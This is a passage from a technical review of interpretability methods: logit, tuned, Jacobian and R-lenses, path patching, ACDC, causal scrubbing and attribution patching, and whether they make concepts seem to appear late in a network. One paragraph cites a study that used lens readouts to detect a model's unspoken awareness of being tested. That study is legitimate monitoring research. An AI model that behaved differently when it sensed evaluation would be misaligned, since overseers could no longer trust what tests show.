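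The researchers' best check swapped internal states instead of using the lens. They took the state at the answer position while the model was judging the sentiment of a sentence, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D after a swap in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in a later one. The tuned lens had predicted the layer of this switch well in three models, including GPT-2 XL, but placed it too late in Llama 3 8B. There, near misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter ranked among the top tokens, so the exact set of valid answers took longer to appear. A readout that requires exact tokens can therefore be late even when the lens itself works well.

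The tuned lens can also err in the other direction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the colour of a planet without naming it, so the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onward, while "Mars" appeared only at some layers, lower in the lens's list of tokens. They argue that the lens picks up early signs of the coming answer and skips the steps in between. Someone relying on it could conclude that the model had its answer before it had identified the planet.

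### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to show those intermediate steps. It is based on what a layer's contents cause, rather than on what they help to predict. The procedure for one layer is:

1. Run the model on a passage and calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the residual stream at one position would change each entry of the final residual stream, at that position and at all later ones. The resulting table of rates is a Jacobian matrix.
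2. Average these matrices over positions and passages. The standard version uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens.
3. Multiply the layer's residual stream by the average matrix, then normalize and unembed it as usual.

In symbols, with t as the position of the change and t′ as the position where its effect is measured:

J = average over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

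The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. In the earlier example with components E and L, the logit lens shows nothing immediately after E. If L responds in proportion to E's signal, J includes L's response, so the J-lens shows the name.

Averaging over many passages removes effects specific to one context and leaves what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. Because the average includes later positions, a concept can appear in the readout without being the next word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the readout is an average over expected future outputs and mostly reflects a few concepts the model may express soon.

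The approximation replaces all the later layers with one fixed matrix, although their actual response varies with the prompt. It also shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together.

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to compare the lenses. Answering each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. On questions with two steps of reasoning, removing the J-lens's directions also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of either other lens.

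J-lens readouts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were most useful between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Before that range, the top words were mostly noise. Within it, they were distinct and tended to persist from one token to the next. After it, they were predictions of the next token. These boundaries are approximate because the measurements come from 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points apart.

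| Lens | What it does to a layer's state | Where intermediate steps were readable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the unembedding directly | About 0.62–0.92 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Tuned lens | Applies a translation trained to match the output | Seldom at any depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| J-lens | Applies the average effect of the later layers | About 0.38–0.92 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The gap between the logit lens and the J-lens is good evidence that a tool can make a concept seem to appear late in the network. On the same model and prompts, the logit lens began to show intermediate steps about a quarter of the network's depth later than the J-lens did.

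The same question applies to the lower limit of the J-lens, where Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. Without using the lens, they found one sign of a real change near a depth of 0.38. They replaced the input vector for a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors, in 40 sentences and for 16 pairs of countries. The internal state varied smoothly with the blend in early layers, but from about 0.38 onward it settled close to one country or the other. This suggests that the model's interpretation becomes fixed around that depth, though earlier layers may still contain information worth reading.

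Other researchers have reused the range. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) looked for signs that a different model knew it was being tested. It averaged J-lens readouts over layers 24 to 58 of 63, or 38–92% of the network's depth. Fixing the layers in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever ones give the best result, but it also means the averaged readouts cannot detect anything in the first third of the network.

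### Reading earlier layers

The range does not hold everywhere. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter to feed images into GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. When they gave the model a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens decoded the parts of the image showing the dog as "grass" until the middle layers. A version of the Jacobian lens decoded them as "dog" from layer 12 of 78, a relative depth of about 0.15.

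The logit lens suggests that the language model identifies the dog gradually over many layers, while the Jacobian lens suggests that the adapter supplies the concept almost ready-made. A separate test supports the second view. A simple probe on the adapter's output separated objects from background with a score of 0.96 out of 1, and the language model's 78 layers improved on this by at most 0.03. Separating objects from background is easier than identifying a dog, so the probe does not fully settle the question, but it suggests that the information may have been available even before layer 12.

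The R-lens is an attempt to extend the J-lens to early layers. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, suspected that errors build up as the J-lens calculation works backward from the output through many layers. Their modified calculation treats the scale in each normalization and the curved part of each MLP's activation function as constants, and splits credit evenly when the network multiplies two signals. These changes don't affect the model's outputs.

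Concepts often appeared at much earlier layers with the R-lens than with the J-lens. On the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. On "Jordan", in a sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

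The altered rules no longer give the true effect of a small change, so the R-lens needs separate evidence that its directions affect the model's output. Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate concept on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the R-lens's direction than when they removed the J-lens's or the logit lens's. When they restricted the removal to the first half of the layers, this held for all but two smaller models. They conclude that early layers contain concepts that a lens can read and that affect the answer. The evidence supports this, but the clearest examples, such as "Japan" for "sushi", are facts closely tied to the word the model has just processed, so they do not show that early layers carry out several steps of reasoning.

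### The GPT-2 replication

An independent replication on GPT-2 seems to contradict the case for the J-lens. It used 60 prompts to compare how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only 1 of 23 layers, and at that layer the two lenses' ranks for the token differed by one place.

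A coding mistake is unlikely to explain the result. When the replication set J to the identity matrix, its J-lens gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, as it should. Calculating J from 150 passages instead of the original 30 made little difference, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still lost at every layer.

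However, the replication's main comparison measured how well each lens predicted the next token, whereas the J-lens had done best on tests of whether a lens could find a concept the model was using but not about to output. Gurnee and colleagues had also measured next-token prediction and found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The GPT-2 result agrees with theirs. They argue, though, that a lens designed to reveal intermediate steps should not be judged by how well it predicts the output.

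The logit lens's success in early layers also comes partly from favouring common tokens, which can be enough to rank the right token highly. The final step of both lenses adds a constant that favours these tokens. Subtracting it worsened the right token's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The logit lens still ranked the right token higher than the J-lens did.

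A second comparison, which looked up to five tokens further ahead, is a bigger problem for the J-lens. The J-lens did worse at every distance, and in GPT-2 medium the gap was wider at five tokens ahead than at one, although one might expect it to do better at longer distances because J averages over effects on later positions. Still, the words that actually follow in a text are not the same as the concepts a model uses to choose them.

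The replication did not look for unspoken intermediate concepts, so it leaves open whether the J-lens can find them in GPT-2. Model size may also matter, because small models can answer few questions that require several hidden steps. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and left smaller ones as an open question. A fair test would use prompts that GPT-2 can answer only by using a known intermediate concept, and check whether removing the lens's direction for that concept changes the answer. Without that test, researchers have little basis for using the J-lens to revise the reported depth of findings in GPT-2 small.

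## What path patching and causal scrubbing can detect

Direct readouts identify the component that writes an answer, but not what that component relied on. Path patching traces the computation further back by measuring how much one component affects the output through a chosen route. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, calls it the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability. Causal scrubbing takes a finished explanation of a behaviour and tests whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. Both methods can detect indirect effects, so any bias toward late layers would have to come from how researchers search and what they leave untested.

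### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues developed path patching for the indirect object task. They paired each sentence, such as the one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over a drink, with an altered version containing three unrelated names. To measure how much one attention head (the sender) influences another component (the receiver), they did the following:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
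2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the altered sentence, while holding every other head at its original value. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would have read in that run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, any change in the receiver's input must come from the sender, directly or through MLPs. The fall in the logit difference after step 4, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, measures how much the route matters.

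Earlier layers can influence an attention head through its queries, keys and values. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier position to compute attention weights, then uses those weights to combine the values from those positions. Researchers can patch the queries, keys and values separately.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. They patched the path from each head to the logits and found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small, whose layers run from 0 to 11, contributed most to the right answer. These Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

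They then asked what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching routes into the Name Movers' queries pointed to four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John), which reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John". The S-Inhibition Heads mostly attend to the second "John", so the next step was to find the heads that write there. Some were Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first, and others were induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John". Induction heads usually continue repeated text. For example, once "Newport Folk" has appeared, they raise the score of "Folk" after the next "Newport". They depend on Previous Token Heads, which mark each position with the word before it. A fourth round of patching found two of these.

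| Class | Heads | Layers | Relative depth | Steps back from the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 10, 11 | 0.91–1 | 1 |
| Name Mover | 3 | 9, 10 | 0.82–0.91 | 1 |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 9–11 | 0.82–1 | 1, after removing the Name Movers |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | 0.64–0.73 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | 0.45–0.55 | 3 |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | 0, 3 | 0–0.27 | 3 |
| Previous Token | 2 | 2, 4 | 0.18–0.36 | 4 |

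Of the 26 heads, 15 are in the last third of the network, but eight of those are the backups. The other 18 are spread quite evenly, with four in the first third, seven in the middle and seven in the last. Wang and colleagues found the backups in a second search, which they report only for the Name Movers. Similar searches for backups in earlier layers might have evened out the full count.

The circuit also gives a fairly clear answer to where GPT-2 small first works out which name occurs twice. The S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. By swapping in their outputs from sentences with one or both signals altered, Wang and colleagues found that the results approximately fit a simple sum:

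logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. "Interpretability in the Wild" traced the source of the position signal by altering it in the outputs of the Duplicate Token and induction heads. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by altering the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. The model therefore seems to detect the repeated name in layers 0 to 6, well before the layers that a direct readout would credit.

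A test on new sentences supports this account. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, also repeating the other name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

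### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit C against three criteria. F(M) is the logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the logit difference when the output of every head outside C is replaced by its average.

- **Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was lower by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.
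- **Completeness** requires the two to stay close after the same set of heads, K, has been removed from both. The gap was small when K was random or a whole class of heads. When an algorithm searched for the worst K, the gap reached 3.09.
- **Minimality** requires every head to matter in at least some setting. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value.

The completeness failure is serious because 3.09 is most of the original logit difference. It is also hard to attribute to particular layers, because each of the four worst-case sets listed combines a Previous Token Head, an induction head and at least one head from layer 9 or later. Unidentified components may therefore be substituting for early heads as well as late ones.

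Faithfulness alone would not have revealed the problem, because a simpler 13-head circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and several others came within 0.1 of the full model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned criteria like these into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Makou and colleagues, reviewing this and related work, report that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, and that the indirect object circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

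### How a backward search can lose early parts

A search that starts at the output can find an early component only if it has already found the later component that the early one feeds into. Suppose each step back keeps a true component with probability 0.8. A component two steps back then survives with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and one three steps back with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. The search would miss about half of the true components three steps back, so its results would be biased toward late layers regardless of how the model works.

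This example assumes that each component has only one route to the output. If a component has two routes of three steps each, and errors are independent, the chance of finding it rises from 0.51 to 1 − (1 − 0.51)² = 0.76. Many early components probably have several routes. In the indirect object circuit, for instance, the Duplicate Token Heads affect both the values and the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads.

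Path patching can reach early layers. Wang and colleagues used it to find nine heads three or four steps back from the output, all in layers 0 to 6. However, they already knew what some of these heads should look like. Elhage and colleagues had described how induction heads depend on Previous Token Heads, so Wang and colleagues looked for Previous Token Heads after finding induction heads. A search for an unfamiliar mechanism would not have such a description to guide it.

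The clearest gaps in the early part of the circuit are in the branches that *Interpretability in the Wild* chose not to follow. It traced the queries of the Name Movers but not the keys or values, because the values seemed only to copy the name and the keys seemed unlikely to hold much information about the task. The circuit therefore omits any early processing of the word "Mary" itself.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which stayed active in every test. Removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name. Removing any other single MLP had little effect, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The first MLP may do general work that every task needs, but the circuit still omits an early component with a larger effect than most of the heads it includes.

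### Testing a whole set of routes

The original form of path patching tests one connection at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to test a claim about any set of routes through a network. In a small network with two blocks, f0 and f1, that each add their output to the running total, the result for input x is:

output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

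The input appears four times, once for each route to the output. To test the claim that only some routes matter, the experimenter gives those routes the real input and gives all the others a different one. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. The score compares the change that remains with the change from a baseline that treats every route under study as unimportant:

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained change / average baseline change)

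Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The account explained much less of the model's behavior than its simplicity might suggest, and they improved it in three rounds.

| What the explanation includes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Previous-token information for the keys, and the plain token for queries and values | 28.2% |
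| What first-layer heads compute at the matching positions | 48.6% |
| Matches of up to three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| A tendency of one induction head to repeat earlier words in general | 73.5% |

Each round of the experiment restored routes from the input or the first layer that the previous version had treated as unimportant. Testing a set of routes can therefore reveal missing early parts if someone has claimed that they do not matter. But the induction heads in this model are in the second of its two layers, so the missing information could only have come from the input or the first layer. The experiment does not show how well the method would expose early omissions in a model with 50 layers.

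An explanation can also score highly while omitting relevant components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that determine an output by majority vote. An explanation that includes just over half of them scores perfectly, because the rest never change the result.

Their experiment on GPT-2 small shows how the choice of components to test can make such a list appear concentrated in late layers. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" to test which heads use the first number to predict the second. A hypothesis that kept only two heads, in layers 8 and 9, scored 72.8%, and one that kept eight of the 144 heads scored 98.0%. They left all the MLPs intact, including the early ones, so these scores compare attention heads with one another and are weak evidence of how much of the network's computation happens in late layers.

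### Automating the search

Researchers have since automated the backward search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced, treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. It starts at the output and tries to cut each incoming edge by replacing what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. It then measures the KL divergence, which is how far the trimmed model's predictions are from the full model's, and makes the cut permanent if:

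KL divergence after the cut − KL divergence before the cut < τ

Here τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. ACDC then moves back to the next component and continues until it reaches the input.

On the indirect object task, an ACDC run with τ = 0.0575 kept nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, overstates this result by saying that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuit. It is unclear how much of the early circuit the run recovered, because Conmy and colleagues list Previous Token Heads among the nine in one passage and say in another that the run missed them. With τ lowered to about 0.004, ACDC kept 443 edges and recovered Previous Token Heads, along with many heads the original study did not report.

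Some of the components that ACDC missed were in late layers. With KL divergence, it found the Negative Name Mover Heads, in layers 10 and 11, only at very low thresholds. With the logit difference, it missed them at every threshold. Removing a component that lowers the right answer's score increases the logit difference, so a search for components that support the answer discards it.

ACDC's rule could also favour late components in a way these results don't cover. An early head can feed every component after it, while a head in the last layer can feed only the final MLP and the output. Suppose an early head acts through ten edges, and cutting each one raises the KL divergence by 0.01. With τ = 0.0575, ACDC would cut all ten, although the total damage is 0.1, but it would keep the edge of a late head that did the same damage through a single edge.

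Redundancy could have the opposite effect. When either of two components is enough to produce an output, ACDC removes the first one it tests and keeps the other, as Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a toy model. In most of their experiments it tested later layers first, so if the two components were in different layers, ACDC would tend to keep the earlier one.

ACDC found early components on other tasks. An earlier study had traced by hand how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC recovered all five types of component from that study, using 68 of about 32,000 edges. One of its circuits ran from the first MLP through heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, ACDC recovered heads from every layer. These results make a strong late-layer bias in ACDC unlikely, although researchers had already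 studied both tasks and could choose the threshold and measure that worked best.

Repeated runs of ACDC can also give different circuits. Makou and colleagues ran it 75 times on five Pythia models, using a task that requires copying a repeated sequence. The circuits differed even between runs on the same kind of input, but edges found in one condition usually worked in the others too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So if one run leaves out an early edge, that is weak evidence that the edge is unimportant.

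The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide missing edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, including those the search did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A selected early component may then get credit for routes that the search had cut.

### Causal scrubbing

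Path patching tests only whether certain routes matter, while causal scrubbing also tests a claim about what each part computes. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In this method, an explanation consists of a graph of the model's own computation, a simpler graph of what the model is thought to compute, and a mapping from each part of the simpler graph to a part of the model.

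Suppose a network receives three numbers, and someone claims that it checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the claim, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C does nothing relevant. The claim implies that on the input (5, 6, 7), we could replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4) without changing the network's result, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We could replace C's output with its output on any input.

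Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements of this kind that the explanation allows, at the same time:

1. Pick a random input and start at the model's output.
2. For each component that supposedly matters to the current one, pick a new random input that agrees with the current input on the feature that the component is said to compute.
3. For the components that supposedly don't matter, take their values from an unrelated random input.
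4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important component, working back until every branch reaches the input.
5. Calculate the output from this mixture and compare the average loss (a measure of prediction error) with the original model's.

If the explanation is right, the mixture contains everything the model needs and the loss should stay about the same. The usual score is:

share recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

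In the bracket experiment below, the random loss is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not raise the average loss.

### Results on brackets and induction

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Their first claim was that three heads passed the important information to the output, with two checking that the string started with an open bracket and had equal numbers of open and closed ones, and the third checking that no bracket closed before it had opened. The second claim described how the first two heads got their information, including from a head in the first layer, and the third claim described what the remaining head read.

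The first and second claims together recovered 88% of the performance, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The score fell as the explanation became more specific, because each added detail allowed more replacements. By the end, a single output could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

A score of 72% overstates how well the scrubbed model performed. Its loss was 1.22, whereas a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true share of balanced strings, would have a loss of 0.57. The original model was so confident that even a few wrong answers raised the loss a lot. The explanation still captured something, since random answers did much worse, but the score doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the researchers had understood.

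*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, on text where induction tends to help. This account recovered 35% of the performance. A revised account let the heads match three consecutive tokens, let queries and values use the first layer's output at the current position, and gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that look at repeated tokens. It recovered 86%. The paper explains that these tests used only one replacement input for each example, which makes them close to path patching. The 86% is not comparable with the 73.5% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached, because the two studies used different text and different measures. In both studies, though, the simple account failed largely because it left out first-layer computation.

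### Whether causal scrubbing favours any depth

Causal scrubbing tests a given explanation rather than searching for one, so it has no search that could stop too early. If an explanation treats an important early component as irrelevant, the method replaces that component's output with an unrelated value and the score usually falls, as it did in the induction results. The procedure does not penalize omitting a late component more than omitting an early one.

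But causal scrubbing tests only the detail that an explanation includes. In the bracket experiment, the part of the graph called head 2.0 (head 0 of layer 2) included everything that layers 0 and 1 had computed to produce that head's output. An explanation that named only the three output heads would have made no claim about the earlier layers, so causal scrubbing would not have tested them. Someone could therefore describe a behaviour entirely in terms of late heads and get a good score, even if earlier layers did most of the computation. The fall from 88% to 72% shows that adding detail can also lower the score, which gives researchers some incentive to stop at the late heads.

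The amount of computation is another incentive. Conmy and colleagues point out that the number of routes through a network grows exponentially, and that each route needs part of a run. The two-block formula had four routes, and each further block doubles the number. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, so it has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes even at a single token position. Grouping early layers into one large component makes the test feasible, but it loses the detail that would show what those layers do.

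Variengien, who helped identify the indirect object circuit, applied causal scrubbing to it. He scrubbed the attention heads outside the circuit but kept the MLPs on every path, because the original study had not examined the MLPs. Leaving the first MLP out of the circuit therefore could not lower its score. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both the circuit study and *Causal Scrubbing*, later described the results for this circuit as mediocre.

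### When errors cancel

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew exactly, and it often performed well. For a program that added four digits in a particular order, they wrote 24 explanations, one for each possible order. The more wrong an explanation was, the higher the loss after scrubbing.

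They also found false explanations that passed. In one case, a program added up a list of numbers and then mistakenly added 2, so its average error was 2. The last number was always 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false explanation claimed that the program ignored this number, so causal scrubbing replaced it at random:

- In half the cases, the replacement was the same number and the error stayed at 2.
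- In a quarter, −1 replaced 1. This cancelled the program's mistake and the error fell to 0.
- In a quarter, 1 replaced −1 and the error rose to 4.

The average error was still 2, so the false explanation recovered 100% of the performance. Checking each case individually would have exposed the problem, because the error changed by 2 in half of them. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this check and warn that cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly on the task.

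Cancellation does not obviously favour any depth, since the ignored number could represent the output of an early or a late component. Redwood Research mentions a related problem with components that suppress a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. On inputs where the rule works, leaving these components out makes the explanation look better than it is. The Negative Name Mover Heads in the indirect object circuit may be an example. They are in the last two layers, so an explanation of this circuit could score highly despite omitting late components.

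In replies to Scheurer and colleagues, one commenter suggested averaging the size of the change in each case, so that gains could not offset losses. Another preferred to compare the two models' outputs directly. A third objected that this would penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which may not matter to the behaviour being explained. One of the developers of causal scrubbing proposed letting an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that the explanation allows. This proposal seems the most useful for detecting missing early parts, because an adversary could also add detail to a vague explanation, forcing a test of what happens inside its large components.

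### What became of the method

Shlegeris later wrote that there had not been much follow-up to *Causal Scrubbing*. He thought this was partly because the method is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved. He also said he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. Another researcher replied that people had used the method with some success on very small models.

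Researchers still use parts of causal scrubbing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applied a simplified version to networks that decode speech from brain activity. It kept a chosen group of 16 channels, a chosen stretch of time, or both, and replaced the rest with values from another random example. This tests whether the chosen parts are enough, without making a recursive claim about their inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. Resampling a single component takes much less compute than scrubbing a whole explanation, but it doesn't trace each claim back to the input.

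## Attribution patching checked against exact interventions

Exact interventions such as path patching and causal scrubbing become impractical when there are many components to test. For example, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching for all components from three passes through the model. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes a component's influence through later layers, so an early component that acts only through later ones can get full credit. Any bias toward late layers would therefore have to come from errors in the estimates. Researchers can measure those errors by running activation patching on the same components and comparing the results.

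### The estimate and its cost

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as if it were linear for the small change that a patch makes:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The gradient, computed on the corrupted run, gives the rate at which the output score changes as each number in the activation increases. If a patch raises one number by 2 and lowers another by 1, and their rates are 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated change in the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The same formula works for noising, with the gradient computed on the clean run and the sign of the activation change reversed.

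Attribution patching needs one ordinary (forward) pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which works from the output to the input and gives the gradient for every activation at once. A backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so the method takes about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much compute.

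Nanda meant attribution patching as a way to draw up a shortlist of components, which the researcher would then check with activation patching. The check removes unimportant components from the list but doesn't find important ones that were left off, so false negatives do more harm than false positives.

Nanda expected the linear approximation to fail for large changes, and tests on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small were consistent with this. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. A change is large or small relative to the rest of the stream, and an early layer's output makes up a large share of the stream because there is little else in it at that point. The first MLP in GPT-2 also seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, which can take only about 50,000 separate values, and linear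 interpolation between two of them predicts the model's behaviour poorly. These are reasons to expect worse estimates in early layers, but those estimates could be either too high or too low.

The method also works for edges. The estimate for an edge is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. As Kramár and colleagues explain, the first term depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver, so the same three passes provide both, leaving one vector multiplication per sender-receiver pair. On GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, this takes under two seconds for 100 examples. ACDC may be biased against early heads with many weak edges. That bias is easy to avoid here because the estimates are linear, so summing them over a head's outgoing edges gives the estimate for the head.

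### Flat gradients and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, but missed a small minority of them. They traced the misses to two causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head converts its scores into weights with a softmax, which is nearly flat when one position already has almost all the weight. Suppose a position has a weight of 0.999 on the clean prompt, and patching a key lowers its score by 10. The gradient of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.001, so the linear estimate is a drop of 0.01. The weight actually drops by 0.96, to 0.04, which is about a hundred times the estimate.

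Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, the fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

As they define it, the repair corrects the scores of the queries and keys themselves but doesn't change the gradient that continues back through the softmax to earlier layers. Attribution patching can therefore still underestimate the effect of an early head that directs a later head's attention, which could plausibly bias the method toward late layers.

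The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −4.95. The estimated total is then 0.05, which makes the neuron look a tenth as important as it is.

To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and combine the results:

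score = 1/(L − 1) × sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|

In a 12-layer model, suppose the neuron's indirect effect runs through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. These estimates sum to 5.5, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.5, which happens to equal the true effect. This step is called GradDrop, and combining it with the attention repair gives AtP\*.

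The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is weaker than the evidence on saturation. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would require. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons measured over many prompts.

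Saturation can occur in any attention layer. Cancellation needs at least two routes to the output, so it cannot affect a neuron in the last MLP, which has only one. Earlier components have more routes that could cancel. Both problems could therefore hide early components more often than late ones, but we can't infer from this how often that happens.

Attribution patching will still miss some components after both repairs, so Kramár and colleagues also propose a check on the remaining components. They patch random subsets of these and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. From these averages they calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component the shortlist missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so it could miss components that matter only in combination.

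### When two positions carry the same information

A gradient can also vanish when attention is spread over several positions. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, give an example with three positions. A head gives them weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is the weighted sum:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

If the first position's score drops so low that the position gets no attention, the softmax moves its weight to the second position. The output is still 1 × 1 = 1. Removing only the second score also changes nothing. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The head's output depends entirely on attention to the first two positions, but it doesn't change when their scores are removed one at a time.

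The gradient has the same blind spot. Let s(j) be the weight on position j, and let g(j) be how much the output would rise per unit of extra weight there, which in this example is just the value. The gradient with respect to the score a(j) is:

∂output / ∂a(j) = s(j) × [g(j) − weighted average of g over all positions]

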